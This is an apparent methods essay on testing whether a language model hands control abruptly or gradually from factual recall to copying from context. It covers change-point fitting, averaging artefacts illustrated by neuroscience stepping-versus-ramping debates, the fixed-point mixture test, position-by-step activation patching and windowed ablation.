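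The step and the ramp should both include correlated noise. Otherwise the random walk, which has no change point, would fit better just because it allows neighbouring readings to resemble each other. A step is a ramp with w = 1, so the estimated width w shows how abrupt the change is.

Each new run should use a new text, because repeating a text only repeats its hidden states. The researcher could write leaflets about 200 landmarks and use half of the resulting sentences to estimate the levels, the noise and the typical width. For each of the other sentences, the researcher would calculate how probable the readings are under each description, averaging over all possible values of τ because choosing the best τ for each sentence would favour the step and the ramp. The researcher should also analyse each run separately, because averaging the trajectories first can make abrupt changes look gradual.

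If the random walk predicts best, the trajectory gives no reason to single out step 20. A ramp about eight tokens wide would suggest that the readout changes gradually, while a ramp one or two tokens wide would suggest an abrupt change. None of the three probe studies reports this comparison, so their results don't show whether hidden states jump or change smoothly over several tokens.

Even when the readout clearly jumps, the exact step of the jump is uncertain. Truong and colleagues point out that the error in a change point's estimated position, counted in readings, generally doesn't shrink to zero as the series gets longer. The researcher should therefore report a range, such as steps 18 to 22, and intervene throughout it, and also at earlier and later steps for comparison.

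A change point therefore suggests which steps to intervene on but does not identify a mechanism. A probe for "copied" could jump at step 20 only because some component detected that the latest words match the leaflet, while the model was still producing the sentence from recall.

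## How averaging makes abrupt switches look gradual

Single probe readings are noisy, so researchers often average them over many runs before looking for a switch. But the average can climb smoothly even if every run switches within a single token, because different runs may switch at different steps.

### Twenty abrupt runs, one smooth average

Suppose run i switches at step T(i), so that its control share is 0 before that step and 1 from then on. At step t, each run that has already switched adds 1 to the total and each of the others adds 0. The average over N runs is therefore the fraction that have switched so far:

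F(t) = (number of runs with T(i) ≤ t) / N

Suppose the Eiffel Tower model writes 20 longer sentences, each about a different landmark and with its own leaflet. One sentence switches at step 11, another at step 12, and so on up to step 30. F is then 0.05 at step 11, 0.5 at step 20 and 1 at step 30. The average climbs by 5 percentage points per token for 20 tokens, although no run has a share between 0 and 1. The slope depends on how widely the switch steps vary and can't be used to infer how long each switch takes.

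A gradual rise in the average share is compatible with either abrupt or gradual switches in single runs, but a sudden jump is good evidence of abrupt ones. If the average rises by 0.9 between steps 19 and 20, the share must have risen by 0.5 or more in at least 80% of the runs. If it had done so in only 70%, the average rise would be less than 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85.

Psychologists and neuroscientists met this problem before language model researchers did. In *NMDA receptor-dependent plasticity in the nucleus accumbens connects reward-predictive cues to approach*, Vega-Villar, Horvitz and Nicola (2019) trained six rats to fetch sugar water within ten seconds of a light or sound. On each trial, they compared how fast the rat reached the receptacle after the cue with how fast it did so without one, so that general restlessness would not count as learning. They then kept a running total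 of the differences. In each rat, the total hovered around zero and then abruptly began to climb, but the amount of training before this change varied between rats. The group's average therefore rose gradually, and they attribute this partly to averaging sudden improvements. The rats also kept improving after the change, so some of the gradual rise was real.

### What the spread between runs reveals

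The variance between runs can expose hidden steps. If every share is either 0 or 1, the variance at step t is

F(t) · (1 − F(t))

The variance across runs is 0 before the first run switches, peaks at 0.25 when half the runs have switched, and returns to 0 after the last one switches. If all 20 runs instead rose together by 0.05 per token, the average would be the same, but the variance would stay at 0.

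| Step | Average share in both cases | Hidden steps: runs at 0 | Hidden steps: runs at 1 | Hidden steps: variance | Common ramp: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 15 | 5 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 5 | 15 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

However, variance alone does not prove that the runs switch abruptly, because gradual switches that start at different steps also produce it. Suppose the 20 runs begin to switch at steps 11 to 30 as before, but each takes ten tokens to finish. At step 25, nine runs are partway through, the average share is 0.525 and the variance is 0.17.

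The variance is most useful when compared with the largest value possible for that average. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so shares with an average of m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m). They reach this limit only if every share is 0 or 1. Here the limit is 0.25, so the variance is about 67% of the maximum. It would be 100% for hidden steps and 0% for a common ramp. Measurement noise also adds variance, which the researcher can estimate from generation steps well before and well after the climb and then subtract.

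A histogram of the readings at one step shows more than their variance does. At step 20, abrupt switches that happen at different times would give two peaks with nothing between them, while a gradual change with shared timing would give one peak in the middle. Gradual changes that happen at different times would fill the gap between the two peaks.

The histogram can have two peaks even if no run switches, for example if half the runs recall the whole sentence and the other half copy all of it. The researcher therefore has to follow individual runs to see whether they move from one peak to the other. The histogram should also use the probe's linear score, since converting it to a probability can create two peaks.

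### How realignment can create a step

If the runs switch at different steps, researchers can align them on their own switch points before averaging. In the example of 20 abrupt runs, the average would then jump from 0 to 1 instead of climbing gradually. But researchers have to estimate each switch point from noisy readings, and aligning the runs on those estimates can itself produce a jump in the average.

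Suppose a probe's linear score rises by an average of 0.05 per token for 20 tokens. Each token also adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.1, which carries over to later tokens. Each run is then a random walk with a steady upward drift and contains no real switch. A researcher marks the largest rise in each run as its switch point. The largest of 20 random changes averages about 0.19, so the marked rise averages about 0.24, while the other 19 average about 0.04. Aligning the runs at their marked rises and averaging them therefore produces a gentle slope with a jump about six times as large as the rise at any other token, and the increase persists afterwards.

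More elaborate change-point algorithms have the same problem, because they also pick the point where the readings appear to change most. It is safer to align the runs on one signal and test for a jump in a second signal whose noise is independent of the first's.

Vega-Villar and colleagues recorded 186 neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in seeking rewards, and aligned the recordings on the change points in each rat's behaviour. The neurons' response to the cue began to grow before the behaviour changed and kept growing afterwards. Because the alignment used only behaviour, it could not have turned chance fluctuations in the neurons into a jump. The gradual growth is less certain, since the researchers averaged over neurons and rats. If each neuron's response had jumped at a different point relative to the behavioural change, the average would still have looked gradual.

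Probes on neighbouring layers would make a poor pair of signals, because the residual stream carries the same fluctuations from one layer to the next. It is better to estimate each run's switch step from a probe, then measure the causal effect of the copying heads before and after that step. These two signals still come from the same text, so the researcher should also run the whole procedure on simulated ramps with realistic noise, to see how large a jump the procedure itself creates.

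Alignment errors can also hide a real jump. If the alignment estimates are equally likely to be off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 tokens, averaging turns an abrupt change in the second signal into a five-token ramp. A ramp of that width would therefore not be evidence against an abrupt handover.

### Neurons that step or ramp

The best-known dispute over steps hidden by averaging concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the monkey parietal cortex. In the usual experiment, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots, judges their overall direction and reports it with an eye movement. When averaged over trials, the firing rate of many LIP neurons ramps up before one choice and down before the other. Neuroscientists commonly interpreted these ramps as a running total of the evidence.

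Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested whether the ramps were averages of hidden steps. They fitted two models to single trials from 40 neurons whose firing rates ramped when averaged across trials. In the ramping model, the firing rate followed a random walk with a steady drift until it reached an upper limit. In the stepping model, the rate jumped once, at a random time, to a higher or lower level. The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better, by a criterion that, like BIC, weighs fit against complexity.

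Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well, with an R² of 0.94 for stepping and 0.78 for ramping. They differed more on the variance between trials, where stepping had an R² of 0.40 and ramping had −0.49, so ramping predicted the variance worse than a constant would have. When the researchers realigned the trials on the fitted steps, the average firing rate was level on both sides of a jump, but they acknowledged that this alone did not rule out ramping.

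The comparison was not quite fair to the ramping model. In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains..."*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) point out that the stepping model could place its jump anywhere in a trial, while the ramping model had to start every ramp at the same time. They estimate that the monkey weighed the evidence for only about 70 to 300 milliseconds, although the dots moved for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. The real ramps could therefore have started at different times in different trials, which the ramping model could not reproduce.

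Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found that the ramping model was also handicapped by having an upper limit on firing rate but no lower one. When the rate fell, it kept falling until the model predicted almost no activity, whereas real LIP neurons level off at around 10 spikes per second. When they simulated data from the ramping model itself, the comparison correctly chose ramping in all but one data set. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, although the data still contained no steps. A comparison can therefore favour stepping only because the ramping model settles at the wrong level, and the same could happen with a probe trajectory.

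*No cause for pause* (Latimer, Huk and Pillow, 2017) compared stepping with a ramping model that included a baseline, and each model described roughly half of the neurons better. Many of the neurons whose better-fitting model changed when the baseline was added had not shown the classic ramp in their averages. *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking...* (Zoltowski and colleagues, 2019) also found that a more flexible ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as stepping did. For many neurons, however, the fitted ramps varied so much at random that they were hard to distinguish from steps.

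Newer electrodes make it possible to follow single decisions without averaging over trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined them into one signal per trial. The signals wandered up and down and spread apart over time, as random walks would. Their correlations also fitted a random walk, in which values recorded at times a and b after the start have a correlation of

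√(a / b), where a is the earlier time

That pattern of correlations is weaker evidence than it seems, because hidden steps can produce nearly the same correlations. In the 20 abrupt runs, the shares at steps 12 and 14 (two and four tokens into the climb) correlate at 0.67, while a random walk would give 0.71. Latimer, Huk and Pillow likewise found that analyzing such covariances did not reliably distinguish stepping from ramping in their data.

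Combining neurons is also a form of averaging. Latimer and colleagues noted in 2015 that if each neuron stepped at a different moment within a trial, the whole population would appear to ramp. Shadlen and colleagues cite experiments that count against this idea. The monkey in these experiments saw a series of shapes that each added a little evidence. If a neuron could step only once, later shapes should have affected it less, because it would more often have stepped already. Instead, the neurons responded to shapes throughout the decision, and the size of each response depended on the evidence the shape gave.

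The same issue would arise with attention heads. If ten copying heads became active abruptly, each at a different token, their combined influence would grow gradually. The mechanism consists of all ten heads together, so its control share really would rise gradually, but it would be wrong to infer that each head became active gradually.

Similar averages can also come from components that do different jobs. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded LIP together with the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps trigger eye movements. The two areas had similar average activity, except for a large burst in the colliculus just before the eye moved. On single trials, LIP activity resembled a random walk, while the colliculus produced extra bursts during 10.4% of the decisions. These bursts came at unpredictable times, so they disappeared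 from the average. When the researchers inactivated part of the colliculus with a drug, the monkeys took longer to choose the affected side, as if they needed more evidence for it. The colliculus therefore seems to help end a decision, which its average activity would not have revealed.

A single trial can also contain both gradual and abrupt changes. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* describes a model in which an internal quantity builds up to a limit, and then all the recorded neurons simultaneously change how they respond to it. A language model could similarly build up a match with the leaflet over several tokens and then switch abruptly to copying.

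Comparing models trial by trial was also inconclusive for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and movement. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity...*, Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021) trained mice to wait a few seconds after a cue before licking for juice. On average, the activity of dopamine neurons ramped up until the lick. A ramp fitted about half of the single trials best and a step fitted the other half. The researchers therefore tried three further checks, all of which favoured ramps:

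- **Thresholds.** A signal that jumps crosses a low threshold and a high one at the same moment. A ramp that peaks at the lick crosses 40% of its height after 40% of the wait and 80% after 80%, so crossing times should depend more strongly on the length of the wait as the threshold rises. They did, with slopes of 0.46, 0.70 and 0.82 for low, middle and high thresholds.
- **Realignment.** When the researchers lined up the trials on the fitted steps, the average showed a brief spike on top of a ramp, with no lasting step. Control recordings changed slightly at the same moments, which suggests that the spikes came from the animal's movements.
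- **Variance.** Among trials with similar waits, hidden steps would have made the variance peak once half of them had occurred. Instead, it fell throughout the wait and was lowest at the lick.

The threshold check works on a probe trajectory without alignment. In a one-token handover from 0 to 1, the reading passes 0.3 and 0.7 at the same step, while in a ten-token handover it passes them four tokens apart. Noise can also push a reading across a threshold, so this check also needs a comparison with sentences that contain no switch.

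### The fixed-point test

When a researcher has only one reading from each run, the fixed-point test can help distinguish a between-run mixture from a change that affects every run alike, such as a growing blend of recall and copying.

Let f(x) be the density of reading x among runs that are copying, and g(x) its density among runs that are recalling. The density is the height of a smoothed histogram. If a fraction p of the runs are copying, the density over all the runs is

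h(x) = p · f(x) + (1 − p) · g(x)

Where f and g cross, h has the same value as both, whatever p is. So if only p changes between conditions, all the histograms cross at the same reading. *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks* (van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn, 2014) illustrates this with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose these are the readings for recall and copying, and that 10%, 30% and 90% of runs copy in three conditions. The averages are then 1.2, 1.6 and 2.8. A single bell curve that moved to those three positions would produce the same averages, but each pair of curves would cross at a different reading.

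| Conditions compared | Crossing point in a mixture | Crossing point if every run shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% (averages 1.2 and 1.6) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10% and 90% (averages 1.2 and 2.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% and 90% (averages 1.6 and 2.8) | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The test needs at least three conditions, because two give only one crossing point and nothing to compare it with. Van Maanen and colleagues estimate the crossing points separately for each participant, then calculate a Bayes factor for the hypothesis that the crossing point is the same for every pair of conditions. In simulations with 50 participants and 200 readings per condition, the test could tell mixtures from shifts once the two underlying curves were moderately far apart (about 0.4 standard deviations).

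They also applied it to the response times of 20 people who alternated between two tasks. One theory holds that people prepare for the new task on some trials and not on others, which would make their response times a mixture. The data were 3.4 times as probable under identical crossing points as under different ones, which modestly supports the theory.

The test performed less well on real data for which the researchers knew the right answer. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, used response times from 44 people choosing between lotteries. They were told to calculate which lottery was worth more on some trials and to choose the one they preferred on others. The researchers drew trials of both kinds in known proportions to build sets of three conditions in which the proportions either changed or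 stayed the same.

They scored the test by how well it separated the two kinds of set. The best score was about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores fell to chance when the proportions changed while participants gradually sped up over the session, which altered the underlying curves. Requiring evidence that the conditions differed before running the test made it stricter, so it missed many mixtures whose proportions changed only a little. Under this requirement, more trials per person generally helped, but adding participants beyond 33 did not.

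Some of these limits follow from the mathematics. In *Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data*, van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton (2016) warn that conditions with identical distributions pass the test trivially, because their crossing points cannot differ. If the two underlying curves, f and g, are very far apart, few readings fall between them, so the crossing point is hard to locate, although a histogram will already show the two peaks. A mixture can also fail the test if f or g changes between conditions. A shared crossing point does not strictly prove a mixture, though van Maanen and colleagues consider a coincidence extremely unlikely.

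Applying the test to language-model readouts is only a proposal and would need its own validation. The conditions could be steps 15, 20 and 25, by which 25%, 50% and 75% of the runs in the first example have switched. Each leaflet could be treated as a participant, with many sampled sentences per leaflet. But a probe's readings may depend on a token's position and the kind of word it is, so f and g could easily differ between steps 15 and 25. Drift of this kind reduced the test to chance in the lottery data. Comparing different versions of a leaflet at the same step would avoid the change in position, but the versions would have to affect how many runs have switched without altering the typical readings for recall or copying.

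## Patching activations one position and one step at a time

Activation patching can test which components drive the tokens before and after step 20. A researcher can patch one position at a time and read the scores at each later step to look for the point where copying replaces recall as the main influence on the output.

### From donor run to measured effect

In the Eiffel Tower test with the "until 1950" leaflet as donor, both years must split into the same number of tokens so that the two runs line up. The researcher patches the copying heads' output at "until" (token 27) and subtracts the score of 1930 from the score of 1950 at step 28. If this difference is −5 in the original run, 4 in the donor run and 1 after the patch, the patch shifts it by 6 of the 9 points between the two runs, an effect of 0.67.

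This ratio measures how much of the difference between the two runs passes through the patched heads, not how much control copying has over the prediction. The model computes the scores for step 28 only from the hidden state at "until" after the last layer, so replacing that whole state would always give an effect of 1, even if copying contributed only a tenth of the push towards the year.

To compare the two mechanisms, it is better to keep the raw shift (6 in this example) and measure recall with a separate donor. That donor could be a sentence of the same length about the Chrysler Building, which held the height record until 1931, with a leaflet that still reads "until 1930". Copying then supplies the same year in both runs, so only recall differs. If patching the recall components from this run shifts the score of 1931 against 1930 by 2, the control share of copying is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75.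 This figure is approximate because the two shifts concern different pairs of words.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Zhang and Nanda patch clean activations into a corrupted run to see whether they restore the answer, which tests whether a component is sufficient. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes patching corrupted activations into a clean run to see whether the answer breaks, which tests whether a component is necessary. If recall and copying both supply 1930, each may be sufficient and neither necessary, so a researcher who patches in only one direction could misjudge both.

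### A map of patched positions and later steps

Let s be the position of the patch and t the step at which the researcher reads the scores. Each pair (s, t) gives one cell of a map, with patched positions as rows and read steps as columns. Half of the map is empty because a patch cannot affect earlier steps. The map's diagonal is the cells where t = s + 1, since the model computes the scores for step 28 at token 27. A patch affects steps after s + 1 only through the keys and values that higher layers compute at position s, so a patch after the last layer affects only step s + 1.

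With the text fixed, one patched pass gives the scores at every later step and fills a whole row. This works only if a single pass over finished text gives the same result as step-by-step generation. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that six models produced the same 30 tokens whether they reused stored keys and values or recomputed the whole sequence at every step. For a 29-token sentence and a model with 28 layers, a full set of maps for one component type takes 28 × 28 = 784 patched passes.

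Suppose the leaflets and landmarks differ in enough details to distinguish copying from recall at steps 16, 20, 24 and 28. The table gives made-up values for the shifts on the diagonal, with copying first and recall second.

| Explanation | Patch at 15, read step 16 | Patch at 19, read step 20 | Patch at 23, read step 24 | Patch at 27, read step 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt handover | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
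| Gradual handover | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 6, 0 |
| Blend | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the model switches abruptly from recall to copying at step 20, copying has no effect before that step and recall has none from then on. If the model blends the two, both have an effect at the same steps. If only the readout or the sampled text changed, neither set of shifts should jump at step 20. Each run needs its own map, since averaging across runs would blur switches that happen at different steps.

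Cells away from the diagonal show what the model carries forward. If patching the copying heads at position 20 from the 1950 run changes the year at step 28, those heads copied the year well before step 28. Testing whether the model stores the switch itself requires a different donor run. The original run's leaflet should now read "until 1950", which contradicts the model's memory, and the donor run should have an unrelated leaflet of the same length, so that the donor has nothing to copy. The researcher replaces the whole hidden state at position 20 with the donor's and measures the score of 1950 relative to 1930 at step 28. A large fall would mean that copying at step 28 depends on something the model stored eight tokens earlier.

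A donor can also come from the same run. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of networks that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, includes swaps between different passes over the same example. The equivalent here would be to put the state from step 10 into step 25. But that state also comes from a different word and position, so any change in the output would be hard to interpret.

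### Fixed text and free text

Many patching studies let the model write freely after the patch. This shows whether the patch affects the finished answer, but once a word changes, later steps differ in their text as well as in their internal state. A row of large effects might then mean only that the patch changed one word and the model continued sensibly from there. Forcing the text avoids this problem, but the patch can make the forced words improbable, leaving the model to continue a text it would not have written. It is safest to build the map with forced text, then use free text to check whether the effect persists in normal use.

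Free generation also makes it easy to patch more than intended. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) explains that the patching code runs again for every new token, so a patch meant for the prompt must stop once generation begins. Otherwise, the code overwrites each generated token's activations with the saved prompt activations.

Researchers can also patch a longer stretch of text by swapping its stored keys and values. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) does this between a base model and its fine-tuned version, extending the swap one token at a time until it covers the full sequence. Doing the same between two runs of one model could show how much of the earlier text's stored state must come from a run that copies before the other run switches to copying.

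### How the corruption method changes the result

The choice of donor prompt can change which components appear to matter. In 2023, some researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the key words, while others replaced those words with similar ones. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching a window of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but hardly peaked at all with replacement. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

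Noise seems to have disrupted the model's normal processing as well as removing information. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads in GPT-2 small find the right name and copy it. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58 in clean runs, but with noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda then restored the output of the heads that normally direct this attention. This recovered the whole score difference when they had corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, but only about half of it when they had used noise.

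The results also depended on which word they corrupted. They missed most of the heads that copy the answer when they changed the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three heads when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". A researcher studying the Eiffel Tower sentence should therefore replace "1930" with another year instead of adding noise, and also try changing other words, such as "tallest".

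Zhang and Nanda advise against measuring effects as changes in probability. If the right answer has a probability of 3% on the corrupted prompt, a patch can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, so a head that suppresses the answer is easy to overlook. The same could happen with recall and copying, since some heads favor recall mainly by suppressing the copied word.

Even a well-chosen donor needs controls, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. The first patches from a donor prompt that follows the same rule with different words. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the suspected circuit, at the same positions. For the Eiffel Tower, the first control could use a leaflet about another tower with a different year. If patching from that run also favoured 1950, the effect would not come from the year in the donor leaflet.

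### Patching between true and false answers

The published experiment closest to a step-by-step map concerns factual errors. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complete each of 61 prompts 20 times. A prompt counted as bifurcating if at least two completions were correct and at least two were false, and 27 prompts met this criterion. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly 3 times (Naypyidaw) and falsely 17 times, with answers such as Yangon.

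Akarlar then patched the hidden state at the first generated token, one layer at a time, between correct and false runs of the same prompt. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Patching a state from a false run into a correct run made the answer false in 54.2% to 87.5% of trials, peaking at layer 20. Patching in the other direction corrected the answer in 4.2% to 33.3% of trials, peaking at layer 24. Akarlar compares a false answer to a valley that is easy to fall into and hard to leave.

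The averages over all layers are far apart, at 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for correction, but the experiment lacks a control for corruption. When the model answered again without a patch, it was correct 10.4% of the time, and Akarlar does not report how often it was false. If these eight prompts usually produce false answers, disturbing a correct run in almost any way might produce one too. Patching correct runs with states from unrelated prompts would have tested this, but Akarlar ran the patch controls only on false runs. In those controls, a state from a correct run of a different prompt led to a correct answer in 12.5% of trials, as did a state from another false run of the same prompt.

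The peaks are weak evidence of which layer matters. If all 28 layers had the same true correction rate of 16.0% and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 33.3% in 24 trials would still be about 55%. For corruption, the corresponding chance of reaching 87.5% is about 58%.

Akarlar also varied which steps were patched and how many, always at layer 20. Correction fell from 29.2% with a patch at the first generated token to 12.5% with a patch two tokens later, while corruption stayed between 58% and 67%. In a separate comparison, correction rose from 12.5% with a patch at one step to 33.3% with patches at four consecutive steps, and corruption rose from 58.3% to 75.0%. Akarlar concludes that correction requires sustained intervention.

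The same single patch, at layer 20 and the first generated token, gave very different results in different analyses:

| Analysis | Correction | Successes out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of window lengths | 12.5% | 3 |
| Comparison of layers | 20.8% | 5 |
| Comparison of steps | 29.2% | 7 |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | 8 |

Both reported trends fall within this range, so they may be noise. The corruption rate for this patch also varied, from 58.3% in the comparison of window lengths to 87.5% in the comparison of layers.

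Akarlar acknowledges a further problem. The correct and false runs diverge only after the software samples different words, which change the input to every later step. The patch therefore replaces the model's representation of one word with its representation of another. At the lowest layer, where the state still mostly reflects the word itself, corruption worked in 66.7% of trials, close to the average for all layers. Much of the effect may come from swapping "Naypyidaw" for "Yangon".

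### One patch that changes how the model answers

A single hidden state can affect a long stretch of text. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's written reasoning about school maths problems and patched them, one token and one layer at a time, into the end of a prompt that asked the same model for only the final number. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems from this prompt and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 19.8%. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% and 99.7% of the problems, respectively.

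That measure is lenient, because each problem had one patch for every reasoning token at about half of the layers. Individual patches succeeded much less often. In the Llama model, 33.6% of patches succeeded for tokens from the first quarter of the reasoning and 22.0% for tokens from the last quarter. When the researchers replaced states that had worked with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer, so most of the effect depends on the content of the state.

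Many patches probably worked by making the model start to reason, so the successful states did not necessarily contain the answer. The Llama model was right in 62.5% of the cases where it wrote out full reasoning after the patch, despite the instruction not to, and in only 10.8% of the cases where it gave a bare number. These results suggest that a state at one position can change how a model proceeds for dozens of tokens, as a stored switch would. But the model wrote freely, so once it had produced a line of reasoning, that text alone could have kept the reasoning going. Forcing the same opening words with and without the patch, then comparing the scores that follow, would separate the effect of the patched state from the effect of the text.

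### A handover between positions

Patching has shown a clear transfer of control from one position to another in one large model. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright". The donor run used the same line but ended it with "fear". They patched in the donor's hidden state at either the last word or the newline that follows it, then let the model write the second line. A patch succeeded if that line rhymed with the donor's word, as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

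In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patches at the last word worked well in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the newline began to work at about the same depth and peaked at 63% at layer 33. Attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui patched five of these heads with only the information from the last word, 57% of the couplets took the donor's rhyme.

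In the 13 other models, patching the newline had almost no effect, even in all layers at once. Yet in the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the newline than from the next token, so those models encode the rhyme at the newline but still use the last word.

The crossover in Gemma-3-27B occurs across layers, not generation steps. Both positions are in the prompt, and the model passes the rhyme between them before it writes any of the second line. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their experiment cannot show a change of control from one generated word to the next. The patching results also come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. The crossover is better supported than the exact rates, because it appeared at the same depth when Ma and Rui added steering vectors for ten rhyme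 sounds instead of patching.

The experiment also shows why the effects of separate patches can't be read as shares of control. When Ma and Rui patched all layers at once in Gemma-3-27B, they redirected 85% of couplets by patching the last word and 67% by patching the newline, which adds up to more than 100%. The rhyme passes through both positions in turn, so a patch at either one can change it. Similarly, if copying used the output of recall, each mechanism could seem to have almost full control.

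### When one position is not enough

A position can matter even if its row in the map is empty, because the model may have spread the information over several positions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in Qwen3-1.7B. The model had to predict sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing each symbol. To predict well, Qwen must estimate the current state from past symbols alone.

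The researchers overwrote the activations in a window of one, two, four or six consecutive positions with those from another sequence, using one layer at a time. If the window included the position where the model made its prediction, patching that position alone transferred the other sequence's prediction almost completely. If the window stopped just before it, patching one position did almost nothing, but patching four to six often transferred the prediction. The larger windows worked best in later layers, later in the sequence, and when each symbol revealed little about the hidden state.

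The same can happen with components. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the full outputs of the three heads that attended most strongly from the newline to the last word had almost no effect on the rhyme, while replacing those of the top five redirected it in 46% of couplets. Patching heads one at a time would therefore have shown almost no effect.

But larger windows are harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues used sequences with different symbols, so a patch over six positions also brings in the other sequence's recent symbols. The model could have computed its prediction from those symbols, without having stored an estimate of the hidden state at these positions. Forcing the same output words in both runs would reduce this problem in the Eiffel Tower case. Windows can also exaggerate an effect. When Zhang and Nanda patched three, five or ten neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect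 was 40% to 75% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. If patching positions 20 to 23 together changes step 28, the researcher can attribute the change to the group but not to any one position.

### Combining sentences of different lengths

A map of one sentence may reflect that sentence's peculiarities, so it helps to combine maps from many sentences. But the maps are hard to line up by position, because token 20 may be the first copied word in one sentence and part of a date in another. Many automatic methods add up a component's scores over all positions, but then a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another cancel out, and many small scores can outweigh a single large one.

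Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured the first problem in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They ranked the connections between components by importance twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once preventing it. The two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.1%, while lists that a single method produced from different subsets of the data differed by 3.9%.

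Their solution is to score each position separately, using a fast approximation to patching, and to divide every sentence into labelled spans. The subject span, for example, contains "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and could contain the two words "Black Plague" in another sentence. On a task of this kind, where the model has to complete the second year, circuits that took position into account reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that didn't, with far fewer connections. Spans defined by a language model worked about as well as those designed by people, provided that model was told which tokens most influenced the model under study.

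For sentences like the one about the Eiffel Tower, the spans could be the landmark's name, its location, its builder, its completion date, the claim about its height and the final year. Every sentence would need the same spans in the same order, as Haklay and colleagues require. Their method adds up the scores within each span, so a switch between mechanisms in the middle of a span would look like a blend of the two. A boundary at the suspected switch point would also make a gradual change look abrupt. The spans should therefore be short, and the researcher should set their boundaries by grammar before looking at any probe readings.

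## Removing a mechanism before and after the suspected step

Ablation can test whether the output needs each mechanism. If copying takes over from recall at step 20, removing the recall components should damage the output before that step but have little effect afterwards, and removing the copying heads should show the opposite pattern. Testing this requires removing each mechanism for only part of the sentence, which is difficult.

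### Why a window of steps leaks

Removing the copying heads for steps 20 to 29 means replacing their output at tokens 19 to 28, where the model computes those steps' scores. The heads work normally everywhere else. *DecodeShare* (2026) similarly restricts its ablations to generated tokens, so the model processes the prompt normally.

Removing a mechanism during such a window cannot affect earlier steps, but it can affect steps after the window ends. Suppose the researcher removes recall for steps 10 to 19. If the model then writes a wrong word, every later step reads that word. Even if all the words stay the same, the removal, like a patch, can affect later steps through the stored keys and values. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about edits that a researcher switches off once the model has read the prompt.

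Removing a mechanism during the window also doesn't undo what it did earlier. If the copying heads retrieved the year from the leaflet at step 22, removing them at step 28 may have no effect, even though they supplied the year.

In *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout*, Struniawski (2026) tested short removals on school maths problems. The experiment silenced 40% of the attention heads in the upper half of the model in three-token bursts at random moments. A comparison condition spread about the same total number of removals thinly over the text. Qwen3-8B solved 93.6% of the problems with no removals, 91.2% with the thin removals and 78.8% with the bursts. It still reached a final answer in nearly all cases, so most of the loss came from mistakes in the working that the model did not recover from after the heads were restored.

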